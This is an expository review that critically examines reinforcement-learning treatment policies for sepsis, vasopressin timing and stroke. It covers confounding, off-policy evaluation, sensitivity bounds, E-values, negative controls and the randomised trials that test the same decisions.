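Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the AI Clinician from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They used 80% of the admissions to learn policies and the other 20% to choose among those policies. For each patient they extracted 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, over up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis, divided into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, called states, and the software treated all patients in a state as interchangeable.

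In each block, the software chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, the same kind of grid that Gottesman and colleagues used. Each treatment had five levels. The lowest was no dose, and the other four divided the doses that clinicians had given into quarters. The top fluid level began at 530 millilitres per block. The software recommended the median dose within each level it chose.

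The team counted how often patients in each state, on each treatment, moved to another given state, left intensive care or died. They dropped any move that occurred fewer than five times, so that the software would not recommend treatments clinicians rarely gave. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death. The learning algorithm, policy iteration, started with random recommendations. It calculated the value of every treatment in every state, switched each state's recommendation to the treatment with the highest value, and repeated these steps until the recommendations stopped changing.

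Because the advice varies with the clustering, the team repeated the whole process 500 times and scored each policy on the held-back admissions with weighted importance sampling, keeping the one with the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units, using death in hospital as the outcome because those records lacked 90-day survival.

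In the external test, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. Each block of delay reduces the reward by 1%, so over a course of 14 blocks, about the average in the Boston data, a policy under which everyone survived would score roughly 87. Converted to death rates, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%.

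Better dosing of two familiar treatments could not plausibly prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, and Komorowski and colleagues did not claim that it would. They wrote only that even a small percentage reduction in deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year. But if the estimate is far too high, it is hard to know how much of the system's advantage over clinicians is real. The language-model system of Pei and colleagues had an equally implausible score, based on very few patients.

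The advantage was also less stable than it appeared from the headline figures. When the team kept the policy fixed and tried 500 models of clinician behavior, the policy's lower confidence limit exceeded the clinicians' upper limit for 66.4% of the models.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients received. Patients in the external data were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have been on one 30% of the time under its recommendations.

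### Why deaths are lowest where doses match

The most widely repeated result came from a simpler comparison between the doses patients received and the doses the AI Clinician recommended. The vasopressor dose was very close to the recommendation 58% of the time, and the fluid dose 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendation, and rose the further doses were above or below it.

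Useless or harmful advice can produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not show that the advice was good. Suppose a rule says never to give anyone a vasopressor, and the records cover 1,000 patients whose doctors gave more of the drug to sicker patients.

| Dose given | Patients | Died | Gap from the rule | Would have died without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 70 (10%) | None | 70 (10%) |
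| Low | 200 | 50 (25%) | Small | 70 (35%) |
| High | 100 | 50 (50%) | Large | 70 (70%) |

Following the rule would raise deaths from 170 to 210, even though deaths are lowest where care matched the rule and rise steadily as care moves further from it. That pattern appears only because sicker patients get more of the drug, which is another case of confounding by indication.

The AI Clinician's advice is far less crude than this rule, but the same effect influences its results. Patients were on a vasopressor only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of the 58 percentage points of matching must come from periods when they were not on one. Many patients in those periods were presumably not ill enough to need one.

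Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the dose gap for their own sepsis policy and got the familiar U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths at a gap of zero. They then did the same for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Both plots had the same shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

The dose levels explain much of the resemblance. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the median dose at every level but the top one is close to zero on the plot's scale. When a policy recommends any lower level, the "gap" is therefore almost the same as the dose the patient received, and the plot shows mortality by dose.

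The AI Clinician's developers later pointed out another weakness in their published curves. They had averaged the difference between the given and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

Dose-match plots predate the AI Clinician. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) presented one as a sign of the "potential validity" of its policy, though it advised against relying on that policy for patients with high SOFA scores. Readers have drawn stronger conclusions from such plots. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was significantly lower when prescribers "followed the AI Clinician's suggestions", but the prescribers never saw any suggestions because they treated the patients years before the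 software existed.

### The 2019 exchange over the AI Clinician

A few months after the original study was published, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out an odd result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?* In most of the study's 500 runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians. Jeter's team had asked for the code but not yet received it, so they rebuilt the system from its published description. Their version used one-hour blocks and 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. These patients were sicker, and 40% died. The best policy scored 40, which the team translated into a mortality of about 30%.

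For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, one patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, the usual minimum target, and the software advised no treatment.

The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied the next month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They objected that a different model trained on different patients cannot be used to judge theirs, and that one "cherry-picked" patient is even weaker evidence. They added that the critics had removed one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all, by choosing only patients who had received both treatments. They also found the patient strange, because the treating clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours while hardly raising the vasopressor. Something outside the record was probably guiding those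 clinicians.

These objections are fair, and a single case cannot show how often a policy gives bad advice. But the rebuilt policy had a much better estimated value than the clinicians did and still recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure, so a good score does not rule out such advice.

The developers attributed the no-drug policy's high score to a bias towards healthier, untreated patients, which Gottesman and colleagues had also found. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from this bias because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. Their explanation of the no-drug score is correct, but it means that weighted importance sampling can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. The AI Clinician's greater use of vasopressor also does not show that its own score is reliable, because patients whose treatment happens to match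 a policy can be unusual in other ways, such as having very short stays.

Komorowski and colleagues also released two checks. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past patients had received the treatment that the AI Clinician advised. They offered this as evidence that the system avoids rare decisions, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had received the advised treatment. The second check simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the clinicians' own policy and produced a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. However, this check does not test how well the simulation predicts outcomes when the AI Clinician's advice differs from what clinicians did, and the system's value depends on those outcomes.

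Part of the dispute was about what the software should be rewarded for. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward it for keeping blood pressure up, since a policy that learns only from survival may never learn to use vasopressors to correct low blood pressure. The developers replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve such measures have sometimes reduced survival. Both concerns are reasonable. Survival is what patients care about, but one outcome at the end of a stay gives very little information about any single dose.

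Both sides agreed that the system was not ready to be a medical device. The developers described it as "nowhere near ready" and called for prospective testing.

### Too little treatment for the sickest

The critics' plot shows a single patient, but Gottesman and colleagues saw similar undertreatment of the sickest patients in their learned policies. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, found the same thing in 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, using a neural-network method similar to those in earlier sepsis studies. Clinicians commonly gave the sickest patients the maximum dose of both treatments, which the software rarely advised. For the least sick, with SOFA scores below 5, the software advised a vasopressor five to seven times as often as clinicians gave one. It had roughly reversed the relationship between severity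 and treatment. Lu and colleagues suspected that it failed to adjust for confounding by indication, or extrapolated to treatments that such patients had hardly ever received.

End-of-life care can add to the problem because doctors stop vasopressors when they judge further treatment futile, and the patient dies soon afterwards. An algorithm that treats this as an attempt to save the patient will learn from a decision that had a different purpose. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude such cases by dropping patients who had been on vasopressors, were off them when the data ended and died within the next 24 hours.

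Gottesman and colleagues describe a related failure in software that could decide only when to put patients on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the team added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

### The same records, different advice

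Small changes in the analysis should not matter much if past records point clearly to one best way of dosing. Gottesman and colleagues tested this by sorting patients into 100 clusters, learning a policy, and repeating the process with the same data and algorithm from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. When the team used 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

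Lu and colleagues did the most systematic check of this kind. They started from a baseline system with one-hour blocks, changed one design choice at a time, and compared how often each version recommended each of the 25 treatments.

| Change to the baseline | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|
| Leave out the patient's earlier treatment | A vasopressor at every time point, and 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid |
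| Four-hour instead of one-hour blocks | 40% more frequent vasopressors, and 34% less use of fluid alone |
| Reward long-term outcomes instead of changes in predicted risk | More high-dose fluid, with the maximum advised 40% of the time in one version |
| Use a different standard network to summarise the patient's history | Fluid advised significantly more often |
| Change only the random starting values | Similar fluid advice, but widely varying vasopressor advice |

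Only the first of these has a clear right answer. Suppose a patient has water on the lungs after several litres of fluid, so the doctor stops the fluid, and the patient does badly. If the software's data omits the earlier litres, this patient appears to have had no fluid and done badly, while similar-looking patients who got fluid did better. The software then estimates that more fluid helps. All three earlier sepsis studies that used this family of methods left out treatment history.

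For most of the other choices, there is no medical reason to prefer one option. The two networks, for example, perform about equally well on many tasks. The random starting values are the most worrying case, because different ones led to policies with different vasopressor advice but similar estimated performance. A developer who ran the program once would get a policy that seemed to beat clinicians, and would not know that another run would give different advice with an equally good score.

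Lu and colleagues suggest finding situations where policies from many different set-ups agree, then having clinicians and epidemiologists examine those recommendations separately. This would not produce a complete dosing policy, but narrow recommendations are much easier to check. Agreement would not prove the recommendations right, because all the policies are derived from the same confounded records.

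The position paper *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments that varied the learning algorithm, the reward and the method of off-policy evaluation, using records of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The experiments included simple baselines that many earlier studies had left out, such as software that imitates clinicians and policies that pick doses at random. The ranking of the algorithms changed with the reward and the evaluation method, and under some combinations random dosing scored higher than reinforcement learning.

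Random doses of vasopressor are very unlikely to be good for patients. More plausibly, the evaluation methods were too unreliable in those cases to tell good policies from bad ones. Either way, when a study reports one reward, one estimator and no random baseline, readers cannot tell whether random dosing would have passed the same test as its policy. A later thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), again recommends comparison with simple baselines. It also recommends evaluating groups of patients separately to find those whom reinforcement learning might help most.

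### Measurements taken after the dose

Luo and colleagues largely followed the AI Clinician's data preparation, in which the description of a patient in each time block included the fluid given during that block. They removed this variable because it is part of the treatment the software is supposed to choose.

Other measurements can leak information in the same way. For example, a patient's mean arterial pressure might be 55 in the first hour of a four-hour block, then 75 for the remaining three hours after the doctor starts a vasopressor. The average for the block is 70, above the target of 65, so the prepared data show a patient with acceptable blood pressure who received a vasopressor and did well. Jeter and colleagues warned in 2019 that software could learn from such blocks to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them.

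At the bedside, the software has to recommend a dose before anyone knows how the patient will respond to it. If the patient descriptions in its training data included the response to the dose, the software learned to rely on information it won't have when it makes a recommendation.

*Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, is about this misalignment. According to a vendor's summary of the paper, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the flaw affects over 80% of the existing literature and leads to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states. Both figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but the flaw itself is easy to see in the example above. The summary's remedy is a "shifted" alignment, whose principle is to pair each dose only with earlier measurements. Lu and colleagues had already done something similar in 2020. When a patient received treatment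 partway through a block, they ended the block at that moment and moved any later measurements into the next one. They noted that this was rare in the field.

Even properly aligned time blocks assume fixed intervals between decisions, which real wards do not follow. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated trial, found that software trained on fixed intervals can work well at those intervals but adapt poorly when the time between decisions varies. Standard retrospective evaluation could not detect this weakness if the test data had been resampled in the same way. A favourable score could then lead to a clinical trial before the software was ready.

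Shorter time blocks mix causes and effects less. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared several lengths and found the best overall performance and stability with one- and two-hour blocks, though the pattern varied with how the policies were trained. But dividing a stay into one-hour blocks produces four times as many decisions as four-hour blocks, so importance sampling multiplies four times as many ratios. The AI Clinician's developers accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise between the available data and the ability to follow rapid changes.

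### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

The more recent OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning to find a rule for a much narrower decision, when to start vasopressin. When noradrenaline, the usual first vasopressor, does not raise blood pressure enough, clinicians often add vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows blood vessels. Guidelines suggest this as a second step, but no randomised trial has established the best time to start.

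The design avoids several of the problems in the earlier work. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the software chooses only whether to start vasopressin, rather than choosing among 25 combinations of doses. The reward combines death in hospital with shorter-term changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and noradrenaline dose. The team derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

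In these external data, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%, and it would have started the drug earlier in the illness.

| When vasopressin starts (median) | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hours after the start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Noradrenaline dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

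The estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was higher under the rule than under the clinicians' decisions (difference 31, 95% interval 15 to 52). Among 628 held-out patients from the original Californian hospitals, the difference was 15 (interval −48 to 129), which shows no clear difference between the rule and ordinary care.

The study also compared deaths when care did and did not match the rule. This resembles the AI Clinician's dose-match comparison but is considerably better, because the team assessed matching hour by hour and weighted the patients to balance the recorded factors that influence a doctor's decision, including changes in the patient's condition. The odds of death in hospital were lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). For a patient facing the external cohort's average mortality of about 41%, an effect of that size would lower the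 risk to roughly 36%.

However, few patients' treatment matched the rule throughout. The rule advised vasopressin for 2,362 patients who also received it at some point, but only 338 of them (14%) received it in the hour the rule advised. If all 2,362 belong to the external group, as the totals suggest, then another 509 patients neither received vasopressin nor would have received it under the rule. Together, these two groups would make about 850 patients, 8% of the total, whose treatment matched the rule from start to finish. The odds ratio therefore depends heavily on patients whose treatment matched the rule in some hours but not in others.

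The result also depended on choices in the analysis. When Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, giving slightly less weight to later outcomes, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour blocks, or with equal weight on each part of the reward, the results were no longer statistically significant. Lu and colleagues had found that the same kinds of choice change the dosing advice for sepsis, and in this study those choices determined whether the analysis showed a clear benefit.

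The reward may have favoured vasopressin for a reason unrelated to survival. Like noradrenaline, vasopressin raises blood pressure, so the noradrenaline dose tends to fall once a patient is on it. If a falling dose earned reward, as seems likely, starting vasopressin would have earned reward even in patients whose chance of survival it did not change. The separate finding on deaths partly eases this concern.

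The analysis protects less well against differences between hospitals and doctors. Clinicians used vasopressin in 47% of patients in the Boston data and 20% in one of the other datasets. A unit that adds it early may also watch its patients more closely and treat the infection sooner. The paper lists greater vigilance among the possible explanations. When the analysis of patients in Pittsburgh's hospital system included hospital and intensive-care unit characteristics, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away the main result, was 1.46.

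When care matched the rule, the odds of needing dialysis were less than half as high (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49), but the odds of needing a ventilator did not change. Vasopressin may well protect the kidneys, but halving the need for dialysis would be a startling effect from adjusting when one drug starts. The interval is also surprisingly narrow, given that far fewer patients needed dialysis than died.

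The paper cites some support from VASST, a randomised trial of vasopressin in which patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more, though the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.10). It concludes that the rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. Such a trial would be more feasible than one of a full dosing policy, because it could compare ordinary care with a single, well-defined change: starting vasopressin in more patients and at a lower dose of noradrenaline.

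## Checking whether hidden confounding explains a result

Clinicians act partly on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and little of this reaches the database. No analysis of the records can rule out such influences, but researchers can check whether they could explain a result. Sensitivity bounds and the E-value measure how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a finding. Researchers can also use negative controls to look for associations that should not exist if the adjustment for confounding worked. Finally, they can compare the finding with randomised trials of the same decision.

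### Sensitivity bounds

An analyst who uses sensitivity bounds first assumes a limit on how far an unrecorded factor could have shifted doctors' decisions. One common version, the marginal sensitivity model, sets the limit in terms of odds, meaning the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment:

1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

Here e(x) is the probability of treatment for patients with recorded features x, and e(x, u) is the probability given both x and the hidden factor u. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If doctors treat half of the patients with certain features and Λ is 2, each of those patients' odds of treatment lie between 1/2 and 2, so the probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

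This also limits the weights in importance sampling. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, suppose again that the hospital did not record severity. The records show only that 165 of 500 treated patients and 90 of 500 untreated patients died. Without hidden confounding, each treated patient would represent two patients under "treat everyone". With Λ at 2, each can represent anything from 1.5 to 3 patients, as long as the weights still add up to 1,000. The estimate is 495 deaths (165 × 3) if the patients who died get the largest weight, and about 248 (165 × 1.5) if they get the smallest.

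| Limit on the hidden factor | Mortality if everyone is treated | Mortality if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Λ = 1 | 33% | 18% |
| Λ = 1.5 | 27.5% to 41.3% | 15% to 22.5% |
| Λ = 2 | 24.8% to 49.5% | 13.5% to 27% |
| Λ = 4 | 20.6% to 58.1% | 11.3% to 45% |
| No limit | 16.5% to 66.5% | 9% to 59% |

With Λ at 1.5, treating no one looks better whatever the hidden factor is. The two ranges meet when Λ reaches 1.83, and beyond that the records don't show which policy is better. In the version of the example where the drug helps, doctors' odds of giving it were 4 for severe patients and 1/4 for mild ones, so the correct limit is 4. The true mortality figures, 22.5% with treatment and 30% without, lie inside the ranges for 4 but outside those for 2. An analyst who assumed 1.5 would have wrongly recommended treating no one.

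The choice of Λ therefore matters a lot. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change. The largest changes roughly indicate how much a hidden factor of similar importance could shift those odds. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) tries a related approach in a sepsis simulator, hiding which patients have diabetes and using the recorded vital signs to guess how much diabetes could matter.

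This works best when the records are likely to include the most important factor. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of lung cancer prevention, where an unrecorded factor is very unlikely to matter more than smoking. It is harder in intensive care, where a doctor's judgement that a patient is dying may influence treatment more than any single laboratory value and may not be in the data.

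Jin and colleagues also tighten the bounds. Kallus and Zhou's 2021 method used a looser bound than the assumption required, which made its policies too cautious. Jin and colleagues derive the exact worst case for a single decision and choose the policy whose worst case is best. In data from an American job-training programme, a standard method recommended training for nearly everyone, while theirs recommended it for narrower groups as Λ increased. They did not test their method on medical data.

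### Why repeated decisions are harder

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, use a slightly different limit, Γ, which is the maximum ratio between the odds of treatment for two patients with identical records. The paper uses a simple example to show how quickly a small amount of confounding builds up.

In their example, the treatment does nothing, and the same half of the patients will recover whether or not they are treated. With Γ at 2, doctors might treat 59% of the patients who will recover and 41% of those who will not at each decision. After one decision, 59% of the treated patients recover. After ten, 97% of those treated every time recover, compared with 3% of those never treated. Importance sampling would attribute nearly all of these recoveries to the treatment, and more data would not correct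 the error.

Bounds that allow for hidden confounding at every step are usually too wide to be useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as uninformative after more than a handful of decisions for any realistic Γ. Researchers get narrower bounds by restricting how the hidden factor can act.

Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden confounding affects only one decision. In a sepsis simulator, they compared two policies that differed only in whether patients got antibiotics at the start. An emergency physician had told them that unrecorded factors often influence this first decision; an undiagnosed heart condition, for example, can delay the recognition of sepsis. They assumed that doctors then followed standard protocols based on recorded measurements. They simulated data with a true Γ of 5, and their bounds still showed early antibiotics to be better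 until the assumed Γ reached 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides every outcome by Γ, could not rank the policies once the assumed Γ exceeded 1.75.

The assumption is reasonable for a first dose of antibiotics but not for vasopressor dosing, where doctors repeatedly adjust the drug while watching the patient.

Kallus and Zhou's 2020 method and the later one from Bruns-Smith and Zhou let the hidden factor affect every decision but require it to be "memoryless", meaning that once we know a patient's current recorded condition, the patient's past gives no further information about the hidden factor. Frailty and undiagnosed heart failure would usually break this rule because they persist from one block to the next. Bruns-Smith and Zhou accept that their method does not cover lasting factors such as medical history or socioeconomic status. As a partial test, they suggest checking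 whether earlier measurements still help to predict what happens next after accounting for the current ones. If so, the assumption is in doubt, and adding earlier measurements to the patient's description may help. If that fails, they recommend collecting better data or using a different kind of model.

The economics survey describes one application of sensitivity bounds to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. With Λ between 1.4 and 2.5, the recommended policy shifted from mostly fluids towards vasopressors. A policy chosen this way has the best worst case under the stated assumptions, but this does not show that patients would do better on it.

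### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value, the strength a hidden factor would need to explain a result away, in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio below 1, the formula uses the inverse. The formula follows from a limit on how much a hidden factor can distort a comparison. If the factor is a times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of death by b, it can change the risk ratio by a factor of at most ab / (a + b − 1). The E-value is the value that a and b must both take for this limit to equal the observed risk ratio, or its inverse if the ratio is below 1.

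In the OVISS study of vasopressin timing, Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an odds ratio for death of 0.81 when care matched their rule. An odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common, and between 28% and 43% of patients in the three external datasets died. The usual approximation in such cases is the square root, which gives a risk ratio of 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, so

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46.

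Kalimouttou and colleagues report this value. Treating 0.81 as a risk ratio would have given 1.77 and made the result look more robust to hidden confounding than it is.

Their explanation of the number is less accurate: they write that a hidden factor would need to increase both mortality and the likelihood of following the rule by more than 45%. A factor that increased both would make the rule look harmful. To create a false benefit, it would have to raise one and lower the other, as closer monitoring might if it led to earlier vasopressin and fewer deaths.

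An E-value of 1.46 is not very reassuring. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors drained or removed it. A delay that tripled the risk of death could explain the whole result if it were only 1.18 times as common among patients whose care departed from the rule. Even weaker confounding could make the result statistically uncertain, because the same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of about 1.27.

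### A high E-value in a study of stroke drugs

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the Korean stroke study, reports a much higher E-value for a result that did not hold up. Its author, Kihun Rhee, works for JLK, a medical AI company in Seoul. Rhee used registry records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 hospitals after Korean treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The software chose among six strategies involving statins and drugs that prevent blood clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

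The learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors' decisions under fitted Q-evaluation. The estimated gain rose to 0.0101 when Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated within 72 hours, and the E-value was 18.37. Taken at face value, this E-value means that a hidden factor would have to be 18 times as common in one group and multiply the risk by 18 to explain away the gain, and hardly any known confounder is that strong.

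Rhee then removed baseline prognosis from the reward. A model predicted each patient's disability from 743 features, none of which described treatment, and the new reward measured how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. A patient with a very severe stroke who ended up moderately disabled could now count as a success. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way.

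| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, relative to prognosis | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both relative to prognosis | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
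| Disability at one year, relative to prognosis | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". It resembles confounding by indication. When the reward mostly reflects how ill patients were at the start, an analyst can mistake the link between severity and outcome for an effect of treatment.

An E-value cannot detect this because it concerns only factors missing from the analysis. Its calculation assumes that the analysis has adjusted correctly for everything in the records, and stroke severity was in the records. In principle, subtracting each patient's baseline prognosis should not affect the comparison, since both policies start with the same patients and so lose the same amount. The fall in the estimate therefore suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not adjusted fully for how ill patients were. Changing the reward also changed the policy that the software learned,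 which may explain some of the fall.

The figure of 18.37 is also misleading. Rhee calculated the risk ratio from the gain divided by its standard error, which measures the precision of the estimate. More patients would shrink the standard error and raise the E-value even if the benefit stayed the same. Two other assumptions about the standard error give values of 36 and 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard.

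The gain was tiny, equivalent to about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale. VanderWeele and Ding's own conversion for continuous outcomes divides the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. If the whole gain is treated as a change in disability, this would give a risk ratio of about 1.03 and an E-value of roughly 1.2, from which readers could have seen that the result was fragile.

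Removing prognosis can also remove some real benefit if the features that predict disability also predict treatment. Rhee estimates that this could hide at most 27% of the effect. Correcting for that much would raise the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is less than 3% of the one-point change Rhee considers the smallest that matters to patients. A direct analysis also found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes, the type caused by a blocked artery, in any of three treatment comparisons. These hospitals already followed guidelines closely, so there may have been little room for improvement. Software might do more where care varies more.

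From this experience Rhee drew up a six-step checklist for similar studies.

| Step | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation | Scores taken directly from training were 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the cohort | Failed, at 0.21% |
| 3. Calculate an E-value | 18.37 for the largest three-month gain |
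| 4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward | The gain was no longer significant |
| 5. Compare with simpler causal methods | Estimated statin benefit fell by 75% after the same adjustment |
| 6. Check whether subgroup results are stable | Larger effects in severe strokes, but an apparent pattern across hospitals vanished |

Step 4 is the most useful addition to existing advice because it takes little work and revealed a problem that the E-value did not reveal. But the checklist comes from one registry, and Rhee says it still needs validation elsewhere. Step 3 would also need a better conversion than the one in this study.

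### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison where the treatment cannot have had an effect. If the analysis finds an effect anyway, something other than the treatment must be responsible. The control is informative only if the suspected hidden factor would influence both it and the main result in much the same way.

Kalimouttou and colleagues ran two tests. The first replaced death with an outcome that vasopressin should not affect, whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. They found no clear association between this outcome and following the rule (odds ratio 1.17, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.44). We would expect this even if hidden confounding were severe, because sicker patients are more likely to die, but there is no reason for their deaths to fall more often in odd-numbered hours. The test might reveal a programming error or a flaw in the statistical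 model, but it is almost no use for detecting confounding.

The second control kept death as the outcome but replaced the learned rule with a fixed one, starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. Again there was no clear association (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result is more informative than the first because, if attentive hospitals gave vasopressin early and also saved more patients, the fixed rule should have looked beneficial too. However, a negative control should involve a treatment known to have no effect, and starting vasopressin at two hours may well have one, given that the learned rule typically started it at four. A real benefit could also have cancelled out a bias that made early treatment look harmful, since doctors who start a second vasopressor so early may be responding to a patient who is deteriorating fast.

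A better control might be how quickly patients received antibiotics before they went into shock. A later decision about vasopressin cannot change how quickly they received them, but attentive care could affect both. If patients whose care later matched the rule had also received antibiotics sooner, better general care could plausibly explain their lower mortality.

Some newer methods use negative controls to correct for hidden confounding as well as to detect it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines them with proxies, recorded variables that partly reflect the hidden factor. If the proxies carry enough information, the method can recover the treatment effect without the confounding. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that nobody can verify this condition from the data.

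### Trials of the same decision

A randomised trial of the same decision is the strongest of these checks, because randomisation stops hidden confounders from influencing which treatment a patient gets. Two large trials have tested a shift towards less fluid and more vasopressor, the same direction as the AI Clinician's average advice.

Observational studies had suggested that less fluid might be better in sepsis. Two trials, both published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared giving less fluid and earlier vasopressors with giving more fluid first, for up to 24 hours. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports the CLOVERS trial, at 60 American hospitals. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports ARISE FLUIDS, at 51 hospitals in three countries.

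| | CLOVERS | ARISE FLUIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,563 | 963 |
| Median fluid over 24 hours, less-fluid group / more-fluid group | 1.3 / 3.4 litres | 1.1 / 2.2 litres |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 59% / 37% | 87% / 68% |
| Died by day 90 | 14.0% / 14.9% | 16.4% / 14.4% |

The CLOVERS figures count deaths before patients returned home. Mortality was 0.9 percentage points lower with less fluid, with a 95% interval from 4.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher. The trial stopped early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. The main outcome in ARISE FLUIDS was days alive and out of hospital in the first 90, with a median of 76 in both groups. Simply adding the two trials together gives 188 deaths among 1,263 patients with less fluid and 185 among 1,260 with more.

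Giving less fluid had one apparent advantage in ARISE FLUIDS. Only 0.6% of patients given less fluid developed fluid on the lungs, compared with 5.0% of those given more. Staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, and Peake and colleagues caution that this may have affected how often staff reported the problem.

These results make it very unlikely that a general shift from fluid to vasopressors could reduce mortality by anything close to the AI Clinician's estimate, from about 17% to less than 2%. They also weaken the case that the MIMIC-III sensitivity analysis, which shifted in the same direction, is a sign that patients would benefit.

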